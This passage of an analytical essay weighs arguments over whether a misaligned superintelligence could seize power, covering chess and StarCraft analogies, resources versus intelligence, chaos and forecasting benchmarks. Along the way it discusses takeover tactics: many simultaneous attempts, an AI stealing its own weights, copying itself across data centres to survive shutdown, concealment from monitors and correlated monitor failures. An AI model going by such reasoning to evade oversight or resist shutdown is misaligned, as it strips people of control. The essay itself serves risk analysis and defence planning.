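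MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would need to succeed. Launching them together would keep a first failure from warning the defenders about the rest. But preparing more attempts would also give people more to discover. If each of twenty attempts has an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered during preparation, the chance that at least one is discovered is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To keep that risk low, the AI would have to give up some of the advantage of making many attempts.

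### Humans and chimpanzees

Some critics object that intelligence isn't a single quantity that an AI could have more of. Yudkowsky and Soares agree in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, and they admit that gains in intelligence "may not always translate directly into gains in power", since capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they argue that nothing places those limits near the human level. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and humans still completely outclass chimpanzees.

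MIRI gives reasons to think AI could become much more intelligent than humans. The birth canal limits the size of a human baby's head, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

The chimpanzee comparison shows that one kind of mind can leave another too far behind to compete, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* expresses doubt that smarter animals win as a general rule, because the cleverest animal in an area doesn't seem to control the local ecosystem. On this account, humans crossed a qualitative divide, and whether AI will cross another is an open question. One reader of a review in the magazine The Argument objected more broadly that comparisons with less intelligent things are too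 specific to generalise.

The comparison also mixes capability with resources. Humans today have rifles, vehicles and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. One unarmed person facing a hostile troop of chimpanzees in a forest could easily be killed. Human intelligence did eventually produce the rifles, but that took a very long time, and chimpanzees never understood what was happening or organised against it. An AI would begin among people who already have weapons and can switch off power stations, but it would also begin with most of humanity's written knowledge, which early humans lacked.

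### The club player who blamed luck

Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a short story about a man who can't accept that anyone is better than he is. Mr. Humman, who plays chess at a small-town club, thinks he belongs to a "top tier" of players who all know the important ideas and differ only in style. He gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master, Mr. Assi. He loses and blames luck, because he couldn't have known that his line of play would cost him his last rook. Assi had been holding back to give Humman more time to learn something. Assi could foresee the loss, so it was luck only from Humman's point of view.

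Humman insists that no single number in a player's head determines how well he plays. He points out that different players are better at different tactics, and that he recently lost to a weaker player after a bad night's sleep. Tessa, a young woman he meets at the grocery, agrees, but asks him to picture every possible chess position with a small arrow showing which of two players would probably find the better move and by how much. Ratings work because they summarise these arrows. Between Humman and Mr. Neumann, the town's best player, some arrows favour Humman, but nine in ten favour Mr. Neumann.

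A toy model shows how strong this effect is. Each decision shifts the balance by one unit, towards the better player 90 per cent of the time. Over 40 decisions, the better player gains 32 units on average and usually at least 24. The weaker player makes some good decisions, but they hardly ever change the result.

A head start for the weaker player can change the outcome. If the better player begins 20 units behind, the average gain of 32 over 40 decisions is still almost always enough to win. If the better player begins 50 units behind, they can't catch up in 40 decisions, even by winning every one. With 100 decisions, the average gain is 80, and they almost always win again. Skill is the same in all these cases, so the starting gap and the length of the contest decide the result. Real decisions also differ in size, and a single disastrous one can outweigh dozens of others.

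Even in the story, skill has limits. When Humman says that superintelligence is impossible because nobody wins every game, Tessa replies that a powerful alien mind might not need to win every mental contest against every human to take over the world. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the outcome depend on which contests the AI loses. An AI could lose thousands of chess games or business deals and still take over, but its plans could fail if its developers noticed that it had copied itself.

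One reader objected that the arrows depend on some moves being simply better than others, when a move might work against one style of player and fail against another. The reader cited research from the AI company DeepMind suggesting that many games contain rock-paper-scissors cycles among players of similar skill, and that these cycles become rarer near the highest skill levels. Another reader replied that style matters little when the gap in skill is large, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be.

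A different reader imagined two chess programs that never make a losing mistake. One sets traps that people tend to fall into. The other offers a draw whenever the position is theoretically drawn and resigns whenever it is lost. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the first would beat people every time and the second would only draw with them. The outcome Yudkowsky and Soares predict therefore requires an AI that not only plays flawlessly but is also good at turning human mistakes into victory and determined to do so.

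Another commenter wondered what Humman would have believed if the game had included chance and he had beaten the expert. Humman's appeal to luck looks absurd partly because chess has no dice. Others thought Humman was a straw man. One wrote that the informed critics they met argued about matters such as how fast AI would speed up its own research, and never denied that some minds are better than others. Another suspected that most plans need only a certain level of intelligence, and that extra intelligence makes little difference. That commenter still thought an AI no smarter than a very bright person could take over the world if it could act 100,000 times faster.

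### The missing premise about the starting position

Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur because they start with equal pieces, and Stockfish can win from there. When it played without its queen, it still made moves that titotal couldn't foresee, but it usually lost. So the fact that we can't foresee an agent's actions doesn't mean it will reach its goal from every starting position.

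The airport example has the same gap. The friend may be willing, sensible and familiar with the city, but the visitor will miss the flight if a flood has closed the only bridge. A thermostat can't keep a room at 20 degrees through a freezing night if the heater is too small. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a misaligned superintelligence would start from a position from which it could win.

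MIRI offers two reasons to accept that premise. The first is that people build AI to have a large effect on the world, so they give it the access it needs. The second is that a superintelligence would make itself indispensable or avoid detection until it could strike decisively, rather than "offer a fair fight". Another reason comes from Karnofsky, who argues on Cold Takes that AI systems with human-like abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

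These claims are plausible, but they concern security, deployment and detection, and Stockfish's victories provide no evidence for them. A company can find out what its AI has access to, and how well its monitoring catches hidden activity, without settling how clever a future system might be.

### Would a misaligned AI succeed?

Kraus raises this question about the story that fills three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An AI called Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Unlike the chess analogy, the story describes how an AI that begins with little turns its capability into resources.

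Kraus answers that "intelligence is not the same as power" and that each obstacle Sable overcomes is a chance for people to stop it. For example, Sable at one point starts thinking in a language that its developers' tools can't interpret, which more cautious researchers would have treated as a warning. Kraus also doubts that inventing self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

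Sable might also have rivals. Kraus suggests that billions of other capable AI agents could be running by the time a superintelligence appears, and that many might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and exclude humanity. Kraus responds that aligning the agents may be easier than they believe, and that alignment needn't be perfect to keep most of them from joining a takeover. Each side relies on its view of how hard alignment is, so appealing to greater strategic skill can't settle the disagreement.

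The story also assumes a very passive world. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this seriously implausible in a world with AI as advanced as Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The story's world also has no meaningful AI regulation at that stage, though the European Union has already passed its AI Act in reality.

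Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a real superintelligence would find a better plan than any they could write, so flaws in Sable's plan don't refute their argument. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI similarly argued that to defeat humanity, an AI needs to predict the world only much better than people can, not perfectly. Another reader replied that chaotic systems would still prevent it from predicting the results of military campaigns or economic policies, but accepted that it might win in some other way.

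A stronger player often finds a move that nobody expected, so the appeal to unknown plans is reasonable up to a point. But if it can be used to dismiss any list of blocked routes, the view becomes very hard to test. Blocking a route still matters if it leaves the AI with fewer computers, less access or less time, and the argument from unpredictable moves does not settle whether an AI could win from that weaker position.

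## The view that some positions cannot be won by anyone

Erik Hoel thinks an AI could be far cleverer than any human and still have no way to win. On The Intrinsic Perspective, he writes that a machine a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they work on would be no cause for worry, even if somebody built it tomorrow. He thinks people who worry imagine the machine as the hero of a television series like *Doctor Who*, who can think a way out of any trap. The hero escapes because the writers put an escape in the script. Many real problems have no shortcut, and intelligence doesn't help when there is no solution to find.

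### From chess to conquering the world

Hoel starts with a chess engine that has only a king and pawns against a novice. The novice will make mistakes, but has such a large lead that ordinary mistakes won't erase it.

The next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather materials, build bases and raise armies without taking turns. Hoel expects a superintelligence to win easily from an equal start, but thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it started 30 seconds late. It might think a hundred times faster, but "its game doesn't run 100x faster".

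In a simple model of a late start, a player's economy can at most double every minute. If both players grow at that rate, the one who starts 30 seconds late will always have about 71 per cent of what the other has. If the human starts first but needs 72 seconds for each doubling, the late starter catches up three minutes into the game, provided it survives that long. The model leaves out skill in battle, but it suggests that a head start is safest when the player who has it attacks early or already expands about as fast as the rules allow.

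Hoel's last game is "Conquer the World", in which a lone agent must subdue every nation on Earth, starting with whatever it has. Hoel compares the AI to a StarCraft player with a single worker on a map that enemy bases already cover. Hoel calls this a Kobayashi Maru, after a *Star Trek* training exercise that no cadet can win. In the films, Captain Kirk beats the exercise by secretly reprogramming the simulator beforehand, and Hoel's critics expect an AI to do roughly the same.

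Hoel claims that nobody can "consistently" win this game, and one reader pointed out how much depends on that word. An agent that succeeds once in fifty attempts doesn't win consistently, but a 2 per cent chance of losing the world would still alarm most people.

### Superintelligence without a queen

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in less than a day and then beat the chess engine Stockfish. They would bet their life savings that AlphaZero could win a hundred games before a team of all the world's grandmasters won one. But they expect a single grandmaster to easily beat it if it starts without its queen.

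One estimate puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 rating points. If a queen is worth ten pawns, losing it lowers AlphaZero's effective rating by 2,000 points, to 1500. The Elo formula then gives AlphaZero an expected score of about 0.3 per cent against a grandmaster rated 2500.

Nobody played those games, and the method is unreliable. By the same calculation, titotal should have scored about 7 per cent against Stockfish playing without its queen, but won nine games in ten. Leela, an engine adapted to play with a handicap, does far better without a queen than the calculation predicts, at least in fast games. The effect of a handicap therefore depends on how well the stronger player copes with it.

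Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also note that AlphaZero found no secret way to win. It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and most of its moves make sense to experts. They expect that a superhuman engineer designing a fusion power plant would likewise start from known ways of confining plasma, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve the design. It would do this better than people, but under the same physical laws.

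Chess is weak evidence that few shortcuts remain in other fields, because people have studied it under fixed rules for centuries. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves set aside scenarios in which an AI makes a single attack with a virus or tiny robots, because the attack would need to work only once and the resources it used would not matter. A large advantage in ordinary resources might not protect people against such an attack.

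### What the no-win scenario assumes

"Conquer the World" assumes that the AI acts alone, starts with almost nothing and faces united resistance from humanity. Without these assumptions, Hoel's principle can still be true, but it no longer implies that the AI would lose.

Hoel expects a "tangled bank" of many specialised systems, because getting better at some tasks makes a mind worse at others. If so, perhaps no single AI could plan a conquest. But a hostile AI might then recruit or hijack some of the others, and it could also run many copies of itself.

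The assumption about resources is just as important. In the StarCraft comparison, the bases can attack the worker on sight. A real AI would more likely begin as a product that the people with the resources pay to use. One of Hoel's readers thought that humanity might voluntarily give AI control, and cited a scenario from Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus* in which only an AI may vote because it is free of human bias. Once AI systems made most decisions and carried them out, people would be as helpless without them as they now are without electricity. If the systems then turned out to have goals of their own, people would be the ones who could not win.

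This reply changes the starting position but still relies on Hoel's principle, because it assumes that people who had given up enough control could not think their way back to safety. To judge the reply, we need to know how much control people will hand over.

### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people need not hand over much power to AI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that the property at stake is power, "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence. The AI Futures Project quotes and disputes this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

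In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, because that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had a state to carry out his orders, which an equally clever clerk lacked. Power depends on both capability and resources, so a capable AI with few resources may have very little power.

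In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Someone has to turn a new model into a product, users have to learn how to work with it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, even though everyone involved can see the drawbacks of the delay.

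The distinction also affects safety policy. The blogger dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who expect superintelligence tend to assume capability leads to power, so they concentrate on keeping control of powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want institutions to prevent capability from turning into power. They recommend auditing and monitoring AI systems and giving each one only the access its task requires.

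The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that the boldest users will set the pace, whatever cautious institutions do. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it took up at most 3.5 per cent of work hours.

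These figures measure how much people use AI, not how much power they have given it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not allowed it to prescribe drugs, although a doctor who always follows its advice has given it some influence over treatment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. For example, a hospital might let an AI order all its supplies and still be able to switch it off. A better measure of the power given to AI systems would be how many consequential actions they can take without approval and how quickly people could revoke that permission.

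*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI systems short of superintelligence can also be difficult to control if people deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions.

### Earning, copying, stealing and persuading

The most direct challenge to Hoel is that a capable AI could start with very little and acquire the rest before anyone resists. *intelligence as privilege escalation*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the power of having access from the power of being able to break in. A billionaire is powerful because a bank will accept their password or signature. A hacker has no such password but can sometimes, with great effort, break in anyway. On this account, intelligence is the ability to gain privileges that nobody gave you, so capability is different from power but can produce it.

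*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) links capability to power by defining advanced capability as outperforming the best humans at tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". This definition identifies the right systems to worry about, but it doesn't show how much power they could gain while people were trying to stop them.

Each way of gaining resources has a weak point. An AI could earn money by writing software or trading, but it would need an account, which a bank or court could freeze. It could also copy itself, an ability that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among those that could enable a loss of control. But every copy needs a computer, and somebody usually pays for its electricity. Theft is faster than honest work, but it gives the victim a reason to investigate.

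An AI could also persuade people to help it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a superintelligence would know exactly what to say to make people do what it wants, so letting it send emails would be enough to give it vast power. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, are sceptical because being much cleverer than a dog doesn't help you much to get it to give up a bone. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why human ability should be the limit of persuasion.

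That dispute may matter less than it seems, because an AI wouldn't have to persuade most of its helpers to act against their interests. It could pay a laboratory to make a harmless-looking chemical, or hire a contractor to install some servers. These people would be doing their ordinary jobs and wouldn't need to know the plan's purpose.

Physical force is harder to acquire this way. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, and finds that AI's power is currently most obvious over knowledge and public narratives. Power over knowledge can lead to the other kinds, for example when an AI's analysis guides investments or helps an army choose targets. But an AI that relies on people to run factories and carry weapons needs their continued cooperation.

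A rough calculation shows how much the starting position matters. Suppose an AI has a hundred-millionth of the resources it needs, and each time it doubles them there is a 5 per cent chance that people discover and stop it. It needs about 27 doublings and has about a 25 per cent chance of completing them. An AI that starts with a thousandth of what it needs needs only ten doublings, and its chance is about 60 per cent. If better concealment cuts the risk to 1 per cent per doubling, the chances rise to about 76 and 90 per cent.

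The risk of discovery would rise as an AI's holdings grew, since larger holdings are harder to hide. Still, if an AI can grow unnoticed at all, a poor start makes defeat more likely but not certain. To show that nobody could win from such a position, Hoel would have to show that people would almost certainly notice in time.

### Whether people would resist as one

Another of Hoel's readers argued that humanity as a whole isn't very intelligent, because political systems respond to new threats far more crudely than a single person would. People are also divided. Two rival governments might each suspect their own AI and keep it running anyway, for fear of falling behind the other.

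If such a rivalry already exists, it only gives the AI a better starting position than Hoel allows. But if the AI creates the rivalry, or exploits one that would otherwise have done no harm, its skill has overcome part of its disadvantage, which counts against Hoel's view.

Division can also help the defenders. If any one of several companies can shut the AI down by cutting its power or network connection, the AI has to deceive or win over all of them. Division is dangerous when everyone has to cooperate. An effort to remove every copy of an AI from the world's computers, for instance, could fail because a single country refused to take part.

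### People with AI of their own

In Hoel's scenario, humanity has no AI tools, but Barak and Edelman think any realistic contest would include them. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. To take over, an AI would have to beat people who had the best AI assistance available, and their tools would improve too.

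The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Barak and Edelman define an agent as having a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of the agent's past actions. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world, in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Designing a bridge to carry a given amount of traffic is a short-term goal, because people can judge the design on its own merits. A short-term AI may still act in the world, for example by driving a car, but it has no plans of its own beyond the task.

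Barak and Edelman accept that someone may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They argue that people would lose control only if such AIs were also the only powerful ones in several key fields. Otherwise, the defenders could use AIs with short-term goals to match the attacker in engineering, hacking and research. For instance, these AIs could write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. The attacker would still have an advantage in long-range strategy, but Barak and Edelman think it would be small because the distant future is too chaotic to predict.

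As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who became chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above and earned a third as much. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect top executives to score about 3 above. But in the same data, executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from about 0.4 in the smallest group. The data also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

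One reader disputed the claim that short-term AI systems can be just as powerful, objecting that scientists and engineers need long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many companies, meanwhile, plan only for the next quarter. If the best research depends on planning over years, defenders who use only short-term AI will fall behind.

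Chess raises another difficulty, which Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, human-engine teams could consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Barak and Edelman expect running a company or a country to be different. If they are wrong, the firm with the human chief executive will lose, and a defence that waits for human decisions will be slower than an attack that doesn't.

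The defenders' AI might also be weaker than the attacker's. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricting AI is useful while systems are close to human level, but says that relying on it to stop a superintelligence would be like relying on ordinary web security to stop Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency. This comparison depends on the attacker having better tools, which is likelier if one system pulls far ahead before others can catch up, so it doesn't refute Barak and Edelman's reasoning about evenly matched tools.

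Equally capable defenders could still fail together. Suppose five AI monitors each have a one-in-five chance of missing an attack. If their failures are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 attempts. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five could miss it one time in five. Defenders could reduce this risk by using models built by different companies in different ways, but models trained on much the same data may still share undiscovered weaknesses.

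## The view that the world is too unpredictable for skill to decide

A planner needs some idea of what its actions will lead to, so if nobody can see far enough ahead, an AI could be much cleverer than people and still gain little from it. Heninger and Johnson (2023) make this case in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They imagine an AI with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics, and argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even this AI couldn't do them well.

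People who hold this view argue against an idea from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In 1814 he wrote that for a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, "nothing would be uncertain". A real planner knows these things only approximately, and in some systems predictions based on approximations soon become useless.

### How small errors grow

In a chaotic system, a small error about the present grows exponentially. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point. If you apply it twelve times, 0.2 comes back to 0.2, but 0.2001 ends up at about 0.61. The rule involves no chance, but someone who knew the starting number only to three decimal places couldn't predict which result to expect.

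Suppose an error starts at size ε and doubles at every step, so that after n steps it is 2ⁿε. If a prediction is useful only while the error is below some tolerance T, it stays useful for

n = log₂(T/ε) steps.

If errors double at each step, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends a prediction by about ten steps (log₂ 1,000), and another ten steps require another thousandfold improvement. If errors in weather forecasts doubled every day, turning a ten-day forecast into a twenty-day one would take a thousandfold gain in precision. Actual forecasts for the first few days have improved steadily, but Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate.

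No planner can reduce ε to zero, because instruments have limited precision and outside forces disturb the system. Heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that better instruments can't remove.

It is less clear how far this applies to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically under some conditions but not others, and Heninger and Johnson treat whether the whole brain is chaotic as an open question. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over anyone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, replied that people manipulate one another all the time without being superintelligent. A fraudster who emails ten thousand people doesn't need to know what any one of them will do, as long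 as a few reply.

### Problems that outgrow any computer

A planner also has to search through possible plans, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 60 million billion routes. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ operations to solve, a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time.

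The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against a sudden leap to superintelligence. He pointed to chemistry, where simulating molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the full argument, which is that most problems that matter are hard in this way, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals. The rewards for doing so are also only slightly larger, and on this view they make little difference in the long run.

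Branwen finds each of these steps doubtful or false. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, but planners often don't need a solution that is exact or covers the worst case. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. A planner can also change the problem, as when warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that a robot that sees poorly can still find its way.

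Small advantages can also bring large rewards. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1 per cent every year can become very rich. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that robots wouldn't need to solve the hardest problems to defeat humanity, because better rules of thumb than ours would be enough.

This reply is convincing about problems that nobody is deliberately making harder, but an opponent may make them harder. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, is fast on ordinary lists, but Branwen notes that an attacker who chooses the list can make it very slow. Encryption protects messages by giving an eavesdropper a hard problem, though the eavesdropper may not have to solve it. The US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped undersea cables and obtained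 private keys by subpoena.

### Mistakes at the edge of ability

More capable agents still make mistakes, because they tend to attempt harder things. A chess player who enters a stronger tournament every time their rating rises will keep losing about as many games. Similarly, a superintelligence that attempted something far beyond human ability might be working at the limit of its own ability. It would then have to rely on theories untested under those conditions, and its mistakes could be large enough for people to notice and exploit.

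A lack of practice would make such mistakes more likely. Sotala cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers perform poorly. Weather forecasters repeat the same kind of task and soon find out whether they were right. An AI could practise parts of a takeover in this way, such as breaking into computers, but it couldn't rehearse how every government on Earth would respond.

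This argument is less reassuring the easier a takeover would be for the AI. A grandmaster playing a beginner makes mistakes, but hardly any of them matter. An AI with a large enough lead could choose a plan well within its ability and leave room for error. People would also have to find a mistake in time to benefit from it, as players have done with flaws in superhuman Go programs.

### Steering instead of predicting

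Many plans don't require long-range prediction. A broom balanced upright on your hand would fall in about a second if you held your hand still, but you can keep it up for minutes by watching it and correcting each wobble. One of the LessWrong commenters made the same point about pinball. An expert can't predict the ball's path for long, but tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it.

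Suppose errors double at every step, but the planner measures the system after each step, with an error of ε, and corrects any deviation it sees. The error then never exceeds 2ε, however long the plan lasts. If the planner checks only every tenth step, the error can reach about 1,000ε. A planner that checks regularly needs to predict only as far as the next check.

The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather. In the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase, which Branwen quotes, he said that "all processes that are unstable we shall control". Some seventy years later, people still can't steer the weather. One LessWrong commenter argued that chaotic systems should be easy to steer, because a tiny push eventually has a large effect. But an error in the planner's knowledge grows just as fast as the effect of the push, so a tiny push is useful only to a planner who knows the system's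 state more precisely than the push will change it.

Opponents make steering harder still. Another commenter pointed out that people who react more quickly can cancel an intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design it. They can also make themselves unpredictable, for example by rolling dice to decide which servers to inspect. A planner also loses control of a chaotic system if it loses contact with it. Steering therefore requires sensors, communications and some means of acting, and an AI without these resources can't use feedback to make up for poor foresight.

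### Plans that tolerate surprises

A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it can rely on making money over a year. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such patterns. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

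A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on what it can't foresee. Suppose an AI tries to keep running by placing copies of itself in ten data centres. If people have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding and shutting down each copy, at least one survives about 99.9 per cent of the time, and the AI doesn't have to predict which.

Unpredictability also affects the people trying to stop the AI. It helps whichever side would otherwise be likely to lose, so it protects humanity only if the AI is ahead. Suppose each side's performance varies around its usual level, and the AI's usual level is three units higher. If the standard deviation of each side's performance is one unit, the AI wins about 98 per cent of the time. If it is three units, the AI is still the clear favourite but wins only about 76 per cent of the time. If the AI instead starts with so little that its usual level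 is three units lower, the same increase in standard deviation raises its chance of winning from about 2 to 24 per cent.

### How well AI forecasts real events

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI forecasters should catch up with them and then stop improving. By late 2026 AI forecasters had roughly caught up, but it is still unclear whether they will improve further.

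The main benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

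The gap closed a little sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute expected. Early in 2026, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that AI would draw level in November. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters by July. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

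Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see. One earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none had clearly beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

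The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems by recruiting ten professional forecasters for each contest and hiding their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. It scores a team made up of the ten best bots against the team of professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

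| Contest | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots alike, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026). De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, and has since worked with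 a company that builds forecasting agents.

Luck makes all these rankings less reliable. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster with a lot of random error in their answers would beat a perfect one 24 per cent of the time.

### How much room is left

ForecastBench also reports accuracy on a scale where an uninformed guess scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, as Epoch AI explains. In July the superforecasters scored 69.3, according to Lightning Rod, a company whose own system scored 67.7. The superforecasters were less than two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect foresight. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap can be closed. If every question were about the toss of a fair coin, even the best possible forecaster would score 50.

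Differences between people suggest some room to improve on typical human forecasting. Sotala notes that superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other forecasters in the same project were about events 100 days away. At least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others. Better judgement roughly tripled how far ahead they could forecast, a much larger gain than the doubling model implies. People also tend to consider only about three causes at a time when they imagine how events will unfold, and an AI could handle far more.

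These contests measure only part of what a planner needs, because a planner also has to know what will happen if it takes a particular action. AI seems weaker at such conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year earlier, and that experts thought AI still lagged behind the top superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with the strategy game Freeciv. Unlike with history, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

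Good forecasters also do badly when a subject changes quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with what happened over the following 18 months, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Alexander gives the example of human and AI forecasters who, in the summer of 2026, gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November. An attempted takeover would probably happen in a world changing at least as quickly. An AI planning one could misjudge what people would do, and people could misjudge the AI's capabilities.

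### Which plans chaos rules out

A plan can't be reliable if it has to unfold over a long time and hit an exact target without any monitoring. Suppose an AI can send only one message before it loses all contact with the world. If its plan needs thirty particular people to react in particular ways over the next two years, no amount of intelligence will make success likely.

Dropping any one of these requirements can make a plan workable. A cyberattack that is over in an hour leaves little time for errors to grow. If an AI needs a foothold in only one of a thousand companies, it doesn't have to know which one will make a mistake. An AI that can read the emails of the people it is deceiving can change its story when one of them becomes suspicious.

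Most ways of gaining money, computers or helpers allow for this kind of correction, so chaos doesn't prevent an AI from pursuing them for years. Chaos protects people most when they can cut off the AI's information and its means of responding. An AI that can no longer see what the defenders are doing has to predict it, and its extra intelligence helps less the further ahead it must predict.

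## The view that the outcome is a matter of odds and of when an AI acts

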